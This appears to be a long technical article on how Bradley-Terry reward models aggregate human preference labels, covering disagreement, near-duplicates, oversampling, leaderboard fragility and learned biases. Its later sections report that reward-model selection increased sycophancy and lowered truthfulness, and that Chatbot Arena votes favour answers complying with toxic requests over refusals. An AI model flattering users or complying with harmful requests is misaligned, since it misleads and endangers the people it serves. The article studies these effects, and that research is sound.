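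With a mixture, the developer still has to decide what the policy should do. The options Halpern and colleagues list include showing the user several answers, writing a consensus statement, letting the user pick a group's policy, and choosing a group at random each time.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Another option is to train one policy to maximise the score for the group it serves worst. But the labels don't determine the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores, and the choice of zero can reverse the result. If we set B's score to 0 for both groups in the 70–30 example, A scores 1 and −4, so B is better for the worst-off group. If we instead set A's score to 0 for both groups, B scores −1 and 4, so A is better.

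*Group Robust Preference Optimization*, the 2024 paper on unanimous labels and DPO, avoids the choice by minimising the training loss of the group whose labels the model predicts worst. For the two groups here, the best gap is 0, because any move towards A makes the minority's labels less probable and any move towards B makes the majority's less probable. The method treats A and B as equally good, whatever the sizes of the groups and however strongly they feel.

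Protecting a small group also leaves everyone else worse off when their wishes conflict. A less extreme rule multiplies people's utilities instead of averaging them. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the product for one person from each half is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so the rule selects the first. Applying this rule requires the utilities themselves, which single comparisons can't provide.

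### Personal reward models

With a separate reward model for each person, a system that answers only that person would not need to combine preferences. But few people give enough labels to fit such a model from scratch. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that share most of the model among all users and learn only a few numbers for each user, such as their weights on several shared reward functions.

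The 70–30 example shows how much this sharing can reduce the number of labels needed from a new user. If the developer already knows the two groups' scores, a new user who chooses B once has a 61% chance of belonging to the minority. After three independent choices of B, the chance is 95%. Estimating that user's gap without knowing the groups would take far more than three labels. But the user may belong to neither group, and the model would then assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Halpern and colleagues also cite concerns that personal models could reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see.

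### Drawing kidney weights from a distribution

Personal weights can't determine who gets a kidney in an exchange, because patients compete for the same organs. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), a follow-up to the kidney study, kept the disagreement by fitting a distribution of feature weights to the same survey. Freedman modelled the weights on age, drinking and cancer as normally distributed across people, and estimated their means and covariances by maximum likelihood. This was possible because every participant had judged all 28 pairs, so the labels showed how each person's choices were related.

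Whenever a new patient-donor pair joined the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew a set of weights from the distribution and used it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The draw represented a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor. As before, the scores only broke ties.

Freedman measured success by how the drawn weights ranked the profile of the patient who received each kidney, from 1 (highest priority) to 8 (lowest). Over 50 simulations of five years each, the median average rank was 3.24 with drawn weights, 3.66 with the single pooled set and 4.06 with no priorities. All three algorithms matched about the same share of patients overall. The drawn weights also reduced the advantage of popular profiles, whereas young, healthy light drinkers almost always got a match under the pooled weights.

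The improvement in rank is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new algorithm had a built-in advantage. It is designed to satisfy the same drawn weights that the measure uses, while the pooled algorithm doesn't use them at all. Random weights can also give two identical patients different priorities on the same day. Some people would consider that unfair, and others might think it accurately reflects a divided public.

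### The case for one pooled score

A pooled score can rank options correctly even when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks options by mean utility when each person's utility for an option is the population mean plus a personal deviation. The deviations must be independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and that distribution must meet a mild condition on its shape. The difference between two such deviations is equally likely to favour either option, so the option with the higher mean wins more often. The 70–30 example doesn't meet these conditions because its disagreement is lopsided. Many differences in taste may be closer to symmetric, and labellers often agree on questions with a factual answer.

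There are also reasons to limit the influence of strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". A method that gave stronger preferences more weight would also give everyone a reason to exaggerate. Under the pooled score, each label counts as at most one win, however strongly the person feels.

If choices are fairly noisy, little welfare is at stake. With η = 1, RLHF without a KL limit loses at most a factor of 1.17 in welfare, and no method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee better than 1.08. In the kidney exchange, a single ordering was enough to break ties, and changing the size of the pooled weights barely changed the matches.

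Splitting the data into groups also leaves fewer labels for estimating each weight. Dividing the ten useful labels on the medicine warning equally between two groups would raise the standard error of the warning's weight from 0.63 to 0.89 in each group. Partial pooling across the groups would limit this increase.

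## How does the choice of answers to compare change the result?

Developers choose both the labellers and the answers they compare. The choice of answers matters most when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, C over B 60% of the time and C over A 70% of the time. The model multiplies odds, so it implies that C would beat B at 21 to 1, but the actual odds are 1.5 to 1. No set of scores can match all three figures.

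Pukdee and colleagues prove which compromise maximum likelihood makes. With unlimited labels, it picks the scores that minimise

Σ share(i, j) · [ p · ln(p/P) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − P) ) ]

Here p is the true probability that people choose i over j, P is the probability under the fitted model, and share(i, j) is the pair's share of all comparisons. The part in square brackets is the KL divergence between the two probabilities, which is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. The shares make up the comparison distribution, so a pair that labellers see ten times as often counts ten times as much.

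If the model is right, one set of scores makes every term zero, so that set gives the minimum whatever the shares are. The comparison distribution then affects only how precisely a limited number of labels can estimate the scores. If the model is wrong, some terms stay above zero, and changing the shares changes which scores are best.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove the error caused by a wrong model. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of choice probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 labels, the fitted scores were about as close to the best-fitting scores as they were without the alteration. But the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the model was right.

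### Testing whether the model fits

Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking whether the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent of each other. If they are, the probability of a label with A chosen and B rejected is chosen(A) · rejected(B), where chosen(A) is how often A appears as the chosen answer and rejected(B) is how often B appears as the rejected one. The reverse label has probability chosen(B) · rejected(A). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of A over B:

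[ chosen(A) / rejected(A) ] / [ chosen(B) / rejected(B) ]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with each answer's strength equal to its chosen rate divided by its rejected rate. The model therefore fits whenever independence holds, and Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence as a sign that it may not fit.

Dependence between the chosen and rejected answers is weak evidence against the model, however, because ordinary data can fail the independence test even when the model is exactly right. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good and half are bad, with a score gap of 3, and labellers who follow the model compare random pairs. The chosen answer is good 66% of the time when the rejected one is bad, but 91% of the time when the rejected one is good. Comparing predicted and observed shares for each pair is a more direct test, but it needs several labels per pair. Pukdee and colleagues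 also expect independence to be hard to test on text, because text varies in many ways at once.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a reward model will work well. Melikidze and colleagues' DeltaQwen pairs meet the condition almost by design, because the larger model always wrote the chosen answer. The score that fits these labels is the logarithm of the ratio of the larger model's probability of writing the answer to the smaller model's. The Bradley-Terry model fits well, but the resulting reward model did poorly on unfamiliar prompts.

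Pukdee and colleagues warn in particular about datasets where someone makes the chosen answer by editing the rejected one. The two texts are nearly identical, so they are far from independent. If the edited version always counts as better, the odds in its favour are infinite, which no finite scores can match. Because every comparison is between an answer and its edited version, the labels give little direct evidence about how to rank two unrelated answers.

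### Near-duplicates

In the example with A, B and C, labellers compare all three pairs equally often, so the fitted scores rank the answers by average win rate, which is 0.65 for C, 0.60 for A and 0.25 for B. Suppose the chatbot also writes a paraphrase of B. People split evenly between B and the paraphrase, and treat the two alike when comparing them with A or C. A's average win rate rises to (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.70, while C's falls to (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.63. A now ranks first, even though people's preferences among A, B and C are unchanged.

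| Choice | Actual | Predicted without the paraphrase | Predicted with the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 74% | 77% |
| C over B | 60% | 76% | 73% |
| C over A | 70% | 54% | 44% |

The paraphrase matters because it changes the comparison distribution. A and C now each meet a version of B twice as often as they meet each other, so the model fits the comparisons with B better and the comparison between A and C worse. Showing labellers the original B twice as often would change the scores of A and C in exactly the same way. A gets the highest score once labellers compare B with each rival more than 4/3 times as often as they compare A with C. If people's choices had followed the Bradley-Terry model, neither change would have affected the scores.

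Language models often produce near-duplicate answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model tends to give a few substantive answers to a prompt, each in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions of each answer in a dataset therefore depends partly on how developers sampled and filtered the model's output, which has nothing to do with what people prefer.

Procaccia and colleagues define a method as robust to near-duplicates if it meets two conditions. First, for any tolerance, however small, there must be some distance such that adding a new answer within that distance of an existing one changes no existing score by more than the tolerance. Second, the scores of the two similar answers must differ by no more than the tolerance. The definition assumes that the observed choice shares equal the true ones before and after the addition, so chance variation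 in the labels can't cause the change.

They prove that maximum likelihood with a ridge penalty fails this requirement, even for exact copies. Their example has three groups of labellers, each of which follows the Bradley-Terry model:

| Group | Share of labellers | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | a, b, c |
| 2 | 30% | c, a, b |
| 3 | 30% | b, c, a |

Option a starts with an average win rate of 0.55 and b with 0.50. Adding an exact copy of the last-placed option, c, puts b ahead of a by 0.55 to 0.51. The pooled choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model even though each group's do, so disagreement between labellers is enough to make the result depend on copies. A developer could merge exact copies before fitting, but Procaccia and colleagues note that merging can't provide the guarantee for near-duplicates.

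### Giving similar answers less weight

Procaccia and colleagues' solution is to reduce the weight of an answer that has close neighbours. The procedure has four steps:

1. Treat each answer's embedding as a point in a space of possible answers.
2. Give each answer in the dataset a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. The weights add up to 1.
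3. Multiply each pair's term in the log-likelihood by both answers' weights, and multiply each answer's ridge penalty by its own weight.
4. Find the scores that maximise the result.

If w(i) is the weight of answer i and f(i over j) is the observed share of choices for i over j, the scores maximise

Σ w(i) · w(j) · f(i over j) · ln P(i over j) − (λ/2) · Σ w(i) · r(i)²

where the first sum includes both orders of each pair and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

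In their illustration, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the dataset has an answer at three of its corners. The weights are 0.375 for (0, 0), 0.25 for (1, 0) and 0.375 for (1, 1). A fourth answer at (0.9, 1), close to the last of these, takes most of that neighbour's weight:

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
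| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two neighbours together have a weight of 0.42, slightly more than the 0.375 that one had alone. As the new answer moves closer to its neighbour, their combined weight approaches 0.375. The proof that the method is robust relies on this limit and on the assumption that each labeller's reward changes smoothly with an answer's position. Under that assumption, each labeller's rewards for near-duplicates are almost equal, so splitting one answer's weight between two hardly changes the quantity that the scores maximise.

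The fitted scores rank answers by a weighted average win rate. If A, B and C each start with a third of the weight, and B splits its third equally with its paraphrase, A's win rate against its rivals returns to 0.60 and C's to 0.65, so C ranks first again.

For a test on text, Procaccia and colleagues used the prompt "Describe Paris". A small language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. It also simulated three types of labellers: 40% liked romance most and food least, 30% liked food most and art least, and 30% liked art most and romance least. In a second dataset, some descriptions focused on restaurants, a near-duplicate of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and the researchers averaged their results over 20 training runs.

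Ordinary maximum likelihood gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. Average win rates predict this reversal. If every simulated labeller always picks its preferred topic, romance has an average win rate of 0.55 to art's 0.50 in the first dataset, and 0.50 to art's 0.57 in the second. The weighted method gave about the same average rewards on both datasets, with romance first each time.

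The experiment is evidence that near-duplicates can reverse a ranking in a neural reward model when each answer appears in only one comparison. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the topics and the labellers' tastes to produce a reversal. They note that ordinary answers to the prompt would probably be more balanced.

### Deciding which answers are similar

Developers who use the weighted method don't have to find duplicates, but they must decide when two answers are close. Halpern and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee holds only for the chosen embedding, measure of distance and space of possible answers. "Take 50 mg" and "take 500 mg" might have almost the same embedding. The method would then split one answer's weight between them, although one dose may be safe and the other dangerous. The smoothness assumption would still hold only if rewards could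 change so steeply between nearby answers that the guarantee covered little more than exact copies.

The choice of space can decide the ranking even when there are no duplicates. In the example with A, B and C, A ranks first whenever more than 40% of the space lies closest to B, and C ranks first otherwise. Procaccia and colleagues mainly used a cube in the embedding space. They acknowledge that much of it may not correspond to any reasonable answer, so they also tried a space limited to points whose coordinates were within a factor of two of an observed answer's. Romance ranked first in both, but two spaces for one prompt are a limited test.

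The formula also uses each pair's observed share of choices however few labels it is based on. The theory assumes enough comparisons of every pair for these shares to be accurate. Since real datasets often have only one comparison per answer, Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as a single option. This again requires a good measure of similarity.

Nash learning, which trains a policy without fitting scores, avoids part of the problem. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies of an answer don't affect the result when there is no KL penalty, but near-duplicates can, however similar they are.

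### Oversampling rare prompts

A developer may also change the comparison distribution on purpose. Suppose questions about combining medicines make up 0.1% of a chatbot's use, and the developer can afford 10,000 labels. If the labelled prompts match actual use, only about ten labels will come from these questions, so the developer may oversample them to collect more.

When the model is right, oversampling doesn't bias the estimated score gap, because the developer chooses the pairs before seeing the labels. If 73% of people prefer an answer with a warning, about 7 of 10 labels will favour it, or about 731 of 1,000. The log-odds are about 1 in both cases, but the larger sample estimates them much more precisely. Choosing by outcome would bias the estimate. For example, counting every label that favours the warning twice would double the odds and add ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the gap.

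When the model is wrong, oversampling also changes what it estimates. Suppose people prefer longer answers to most questions, with log-odds of 1, but prefer shorter answers to questions about medicines, with log-odds of −1. A model with a separate length weight for medical questions can learn both preferences. A model with one length weight for everything has to compromise:

| Medical labels out of 10,000 | Standard error of a separate medical weight | Standard error of a separate weight for other questions | Single weight for all questions |
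|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.023 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0 |

With separate weights, raising the number of medical labels from 10 to 1,000 makes the medical estimate ten times as precise and increases the standard error for other questions by only 5%. With a single weight, the same change lowers the estimate from 1.00 to 0.78, which slightly reduces the model's error on medical questions and slightly increases it on all others.

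The developer can undo this shift by reweighting the labels, which means multiplying each label's term in the log-likelihood by its question type's share of actual use divided by that type's share of the labels. With 1,000 medical labels, the multipliers are 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 for medical questions and 0.999/0.9 = 1.11 for the others, and the single weight returns to 1.00. Reweighting gives the best fit to average use, but a developer who thinks mistakes about medicines are much more serious than other mistakes may prefer to leave the medical questions overrepresented.

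Reweighting can also replace oversampling, by giving the ten existing medical labels more influence, but this makes the estimate much noisier. If the labels are independent and equally noisy, a weighted average of them is as precise as an unweighted average of

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

labels, where w is the weight on each label. For an estimate that all questions share, this gives:

| Medical labels | Other labels | Weighting | Medical share of total weight | Equivalent number of unweighted labels |
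|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,990 | none | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 9,990 | medical labels × 100 | 9% | 1,100 |
| 10 | 9,990 | medical labels × 999 | 50% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | matched to actual use | 0.1% | 9,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | none | 50% | 10,000 |

Multiplying the weight of each of the ten medical labels by 999 gives them half the total weight, but the 10,000 labels are then only as informative as 40. Collecting 5,000 real medical labels gives the same balance without this loss. Putting 999 copies of each medical label in the training data has the same effect as the larger weight, but software that treats the copies as new labels will report standard errors that are far too small. A neural reward model might also memorise the ten pairs.

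Oversampling takes extra work because the developer has to find the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is a medical question, finding 1,000 of them means searching through about a million prompts. An automatic filter could reduce this work, but if it misses unusually worded questions, the labels will represent only the questions that are easy to recognise.

### Removing a few labels

A weight of zero removes a label, so weights can also show how much a ranking depends on a few labels. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Chatbot Arena and several similar leaderboards in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most to the leader's advantage, and refitted the scores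 to check whether the order had changed.

Removing two of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second to first place on Chatbot Arena. Both votes were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these have an unusually large effect on the fitted scores. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

| Data | Who judged | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
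|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Professional tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly indicates that the top two models were nearly tied. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes that each provide 0.2 units of information about its score. The standard error of the score is then about 0.03, while removing one very surprising loss raises the score by only about 0.001. If removing two votes can change the order, the gap must be less than a tenth of the standard error. Rankings based on basketball results are also sensitive to small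 removals, although those results don't depend on anyone's opinion.

Near-ties may not explain every case. Chatbot Arena's operators also publish rankings based on confidence intervals. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where one model was clearly first by this measure but lost its sole lead after a small amount of data was removed. They attribute MT-bench's greater stability to its expert judges and its 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench compares only six models, and its top two may have been further apart.

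Deleting the influential votes and keeping the new ranking would be a mistake. Even when the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold exactly, a model with a 95% chance of beating a weak rival should lose about one comparison in 20, and deleting these losses would exaggerate the gap between the two. Huang and colleagues recommend using the check to find votes worth inspecting, and suggest that leaderboards also ask voters how confident they are. A ranking that passes the check may still be fragile.

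In a reward model, estimates for rare features are the easiest to reverse by removing labels. If only ten labels in a dataset of 10,000 concern a warning about two dangerous medicines, and seven favour it, removing five of those seven reverses the estimated preference. If 1,000 labels concern the warning and 700 favour it, reversing the preference requires removing 401 of the 700.

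## What have real preference datasets taught reward models to value?

Fitted feature weights show which attributes the chosen answers tended to have, but people may have chosen them for other reasons. Suppose labellers care only about accuracy, and pick the more accurate of two answers 80% of the time whatever its length. In this set of 1,000 pairs, the longer answer is usually also the more accurate one:

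| Pairs | Chose the longer answer | Chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is more accurate | 720 | 180 |
| Longer answer is less accurate | 20 | 80 |
| All | 740 | 260 |

A model whose only feature is length gives it a weight of ln(740/260) = 1.05, as if people liked long answers. A model with both length and accuracy has to match both rows, so the length weight plus the accuracy weight must equal ln(720/180) = 1.39, and the length weight minus the accuracy weight must equal ln(20/80) = −1.39. Length therefore gets 0 and accuracy gets 1.39, which is correct.

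The correct result depends on the 100 pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate. Without them, the labels determine only the sum of the two weights. A Gaussian prior would then split that sum evenly, at about 0.69 each, and the model would be indifferent between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. Someone must also have recorded which answer was more accurate, which is much harder than counting words.

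In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) created an extreme case of this problem with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was red in every training comparison. A Bradley-Terry reward model ordered 98% of new pairs correctly when the larger cube was still red, but only 54% when the researchers swapped the colours, which is barely better than guessing. The accuracy of a version that used camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it had mostly learned to favour the red cube.

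### Length

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, argued that reward models are the root cause of trained policies' bias towards long answers. Researchers have tried several remedies, including balancing the data. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, reported that length biases generally appear even with balanced data.

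Balancing can also create a new bias. Suppose a developer randomly discards labels in the table that favour the longer answer until only 260 remain, so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. The first row becomes 253 to 180 and the second 7 to 80. A model with length as its only feature now gives length a weight of 0, as intended. But a model with length and accuracy gives length a weight of −1.05, penalising long answers although the labellers didn't care about length. Keeping all the labels and including both features avoids this.

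### Agreement with the user

Because someone has to read an answer to judge whether it agrees with the user, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the reader in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. The researchers fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to these comparisons, which gives a range of plausible values for each feature's weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

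Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of a response being chosen, though not always the strongest. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. No feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points with the others held constant.

The analysis could reveal little about rare features because its prior concentrated the weights sharply around zero. If a feature varies independently of the others, its most probable weight is exactly zero unless answers with the feature win at least 100 more than half of the comparisons. A feature that differs in 1,500 pairs therefore needs a win rate of about 57%. If it differs in fewer than 200 pairs, its most probable weight is zero even when every labeller prefers it.

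Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, to pick the highest-scoring of several answers. As they chose from more answers, some forms of sycophancy (seeking the user's approval in unwanted ways) increased and others decreased. The chosen answers were less truthful than those the same reward model picked when they added an explicit request for the truth to its prompt.

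However, agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished this from agreeing with a user who is wrong by having a language model judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 answers, the language model matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

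| Dataset | Chosen answer agrees more | Equal | Chosen answer agrees less | Share choosing the more agreeable answer when the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, and take that as evidence against the simple explanation that human labels teach models to flatter. But a weak preference in the labels can have a large effect on a policy. A 59% share corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a policy that initially wrote two otherwise equal answers equally often would end up writing the more agreeable one about 35 times as often as the other. Part of the 0.36 may reflect other features, since the comparison doesn't hold anything else constant.

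The conclusion also fits some datasets better than others. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the chosen answer in Community Alignment was 2.3 percentage points less likely to be the more agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, the chosen answer was 23.4 points more likely to be the more agreeable one, a larger gap than for valid factual claims (14.2 points).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, labellers will often choose agreeable answers for good reasons, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. This is the same problem as with length and accuracy, and the useful pairs are again the less common ones, in which the user is wrong.

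### Features found in seven datasets

A researcher who lists features in advance can miss the ones that matter. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) learned features from the data instead. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learned to reconstruct each difference from about four of 32 features. For each feature, a language model read pairs with high values and described how the two answers differed. A logistic regression then estimated each feature's effect on the choice between answers, holding the difference in answer length constant.

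The researchers left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because embeddings probably don't record correctness. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Deflects or expresses uncertainty | −14 | 23% |
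| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps over changes of mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
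| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement over guidance | +10 | 18% |

On average, the features achieved about two thirds of a neural reward model's improvement over guessing. They also partly matched the reasons labellers gave for their choices. In 5,000 Community Alignment pairs with such explanations, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, while 33% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features.

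The weight on sustainability is easy to misread. Community Alignment's labellers seem to have rejected advice about sustainability because it was irrelevant, as Movva and colleagues found that the prompts had nothing to do with the topic. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the labellers place themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model could still learn to penalise the topic even when a user asks about it.

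The effect of formatting is also hard to interpret. Each regression controls for length but not for the other features, so a feature's weight can include the effects of anything correlated with that feature. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different language models. If the better model also tends to use more headings and lists, the weight on formatting partly reflects the higher quality of that model's answers.

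Some preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes raise an answer's win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly prefer an informal tone, while PRISM's labellers strongly dislike it. Developers often merge such datasets. If the reward model can't distinguish the datasets by their prompts, the weight it learns for a trait depends on how many labels each dataset contributes.

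A dataset also can't measure a preference if the answers people compare don't differ in the relevant way. If both answers to every prompt are secular, for example, the labels can't show how people feel about religious ones. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment used one model instructed to write four answers with diverse values, so its answers differ more in content. Developers can check how the answers differ before paying for any labels, because this doesn't require knowing which answers people chose.

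### Votes against refusals

In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request and deflecting a question each lower an answer's win rate by 14 points. The two weights reflect the dataset's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak tests, a reward model trained on the mixture preferred harmful answers far more often than one trained only on the harmlessness labels.

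Chatbot Arena doesn't instruct its voters to consider harm, and they judge answers to requests they typed themselves. A language model found an explicit refusal in at least one answer in 8.8% of the comparisons. Movva and colleagues checked the pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

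The medicine warning was hard to learn because only ten labelled pairs differed in it. Chatbot Arena has enough refusals to estimate precisely how voters value them. The problem there is which way they vote, so collecting more votes of the same kind would only confirm the preference.

Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the Chatbot Arena votes. It scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, which is still far below the scores of the leading models. Its scores in other areas did not change significantly.

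Reversing the labels also changes which chatbots rank highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on Chatbot Arena's Elo scale, which nearly doubles its odds against any opponent, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. The new ranking replaces some of the voters' choices with the researchers' judgement, so it no longer measures which answers the voters preferred. This is probably a good trade for training a safe chatbot, but developers should disclose it.

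### Scoring every word

The preferences a reward model learns may differ from those in its labels. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models directly by asking "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and having each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process, and each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

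One small model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope". Many of its lowest scores went to slurs and words for violence, but "pathologist" was also near the bottom. Common words tended to get higher scores than rare ones, partly because positive words are more common. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for the "best" thing, word frequency had a significant effect in all ten models, but in only two after they controlled for how positive each word was. When they asked for the "worst" thing, the effect remained significant in eight models after the same control.

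The researchers then compared the models with EloEverything, a website whose users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of people, things and concepts. Users ranked "Universe" first of about 7,500 items, while the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among users and 6,591st among the models. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have caused this. If a term appears mostly in hateful answers that labellers reject, the reward model can learn to penalise the term along with the hatred.

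The site's users are volunteers and don't represent the public, so their ranking is a rough standard. The models also disagreed considerably. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. Labellers rarely compare one-word answers, so the test mostly shows how the models extrapolate. It may not show how they would score the same words in a full answer.

### What remains from the base model

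Some of these differences come from the language model that a developer turns into a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built from Meta's Llama with others built from Google's Gemma. It used psychologists' word lists for two kinds of value: agency (individual achievement and freedom) and communion (relationships). When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever.

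The language models showed the same difference before anyone had turned them into reward models. For any two language models, a reward exists that would turn the first into the second under a KL penalty:

r(x, y) = β · log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. Christian and colleagues calculated this for Gemma and Llama, multiplying the difference in log-probability by the average of the two probabilities so that words that were improbable under both models didn't dominate. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting symbol, lowest for "Love".

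To see whether labels could remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models from both language models on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and stopped changing about a third of the way through. With another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000, and removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000. A third language model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the language model's abilities.

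In the earlier examples, a Gaussian prior gave a feature zero weight if no labelled pair differed in it. A neural reward model has no such neutral default. When labels provide little information about a value, the model's scores still partly reflect the text its underlying language model learned from, and two developers can get different rewards from the same labels.

### Differences that labellers miss

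A feature can also get a small weight because labellers didn't notice it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by changing the Bradley-Terry formula to

log-odds of A over B = default + attention × true gap

The true gap is the difference in score a person would see after considering everything relevant. Attention is low if the difference takes effort to find. The default covers influences such as answer order or a liking for familiar formats.

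Suppose the true gap between an answer with the medicine warning and one without is 2, so 88% of careful readers would choose the answer with the warning. If the default is zero and attention is 0.1, the log-odds are only 0.2, and 55% choose it. The labels would look the same if everyone had read carefully but hardly cared about the warning. Xing proves that choices alone can't distinguish these cases. With a tenth of the attention, it also takes about a hundred times as many labels to tell which answer is better.

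Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the true scores of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but the merits of A are hard to see:

| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B with C | 1 | 1 | 73% |

Most people choose the better answer in every comparison. But B's average win rate is 60% and A's is 56%, so with equal numbers of comparisons the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first.

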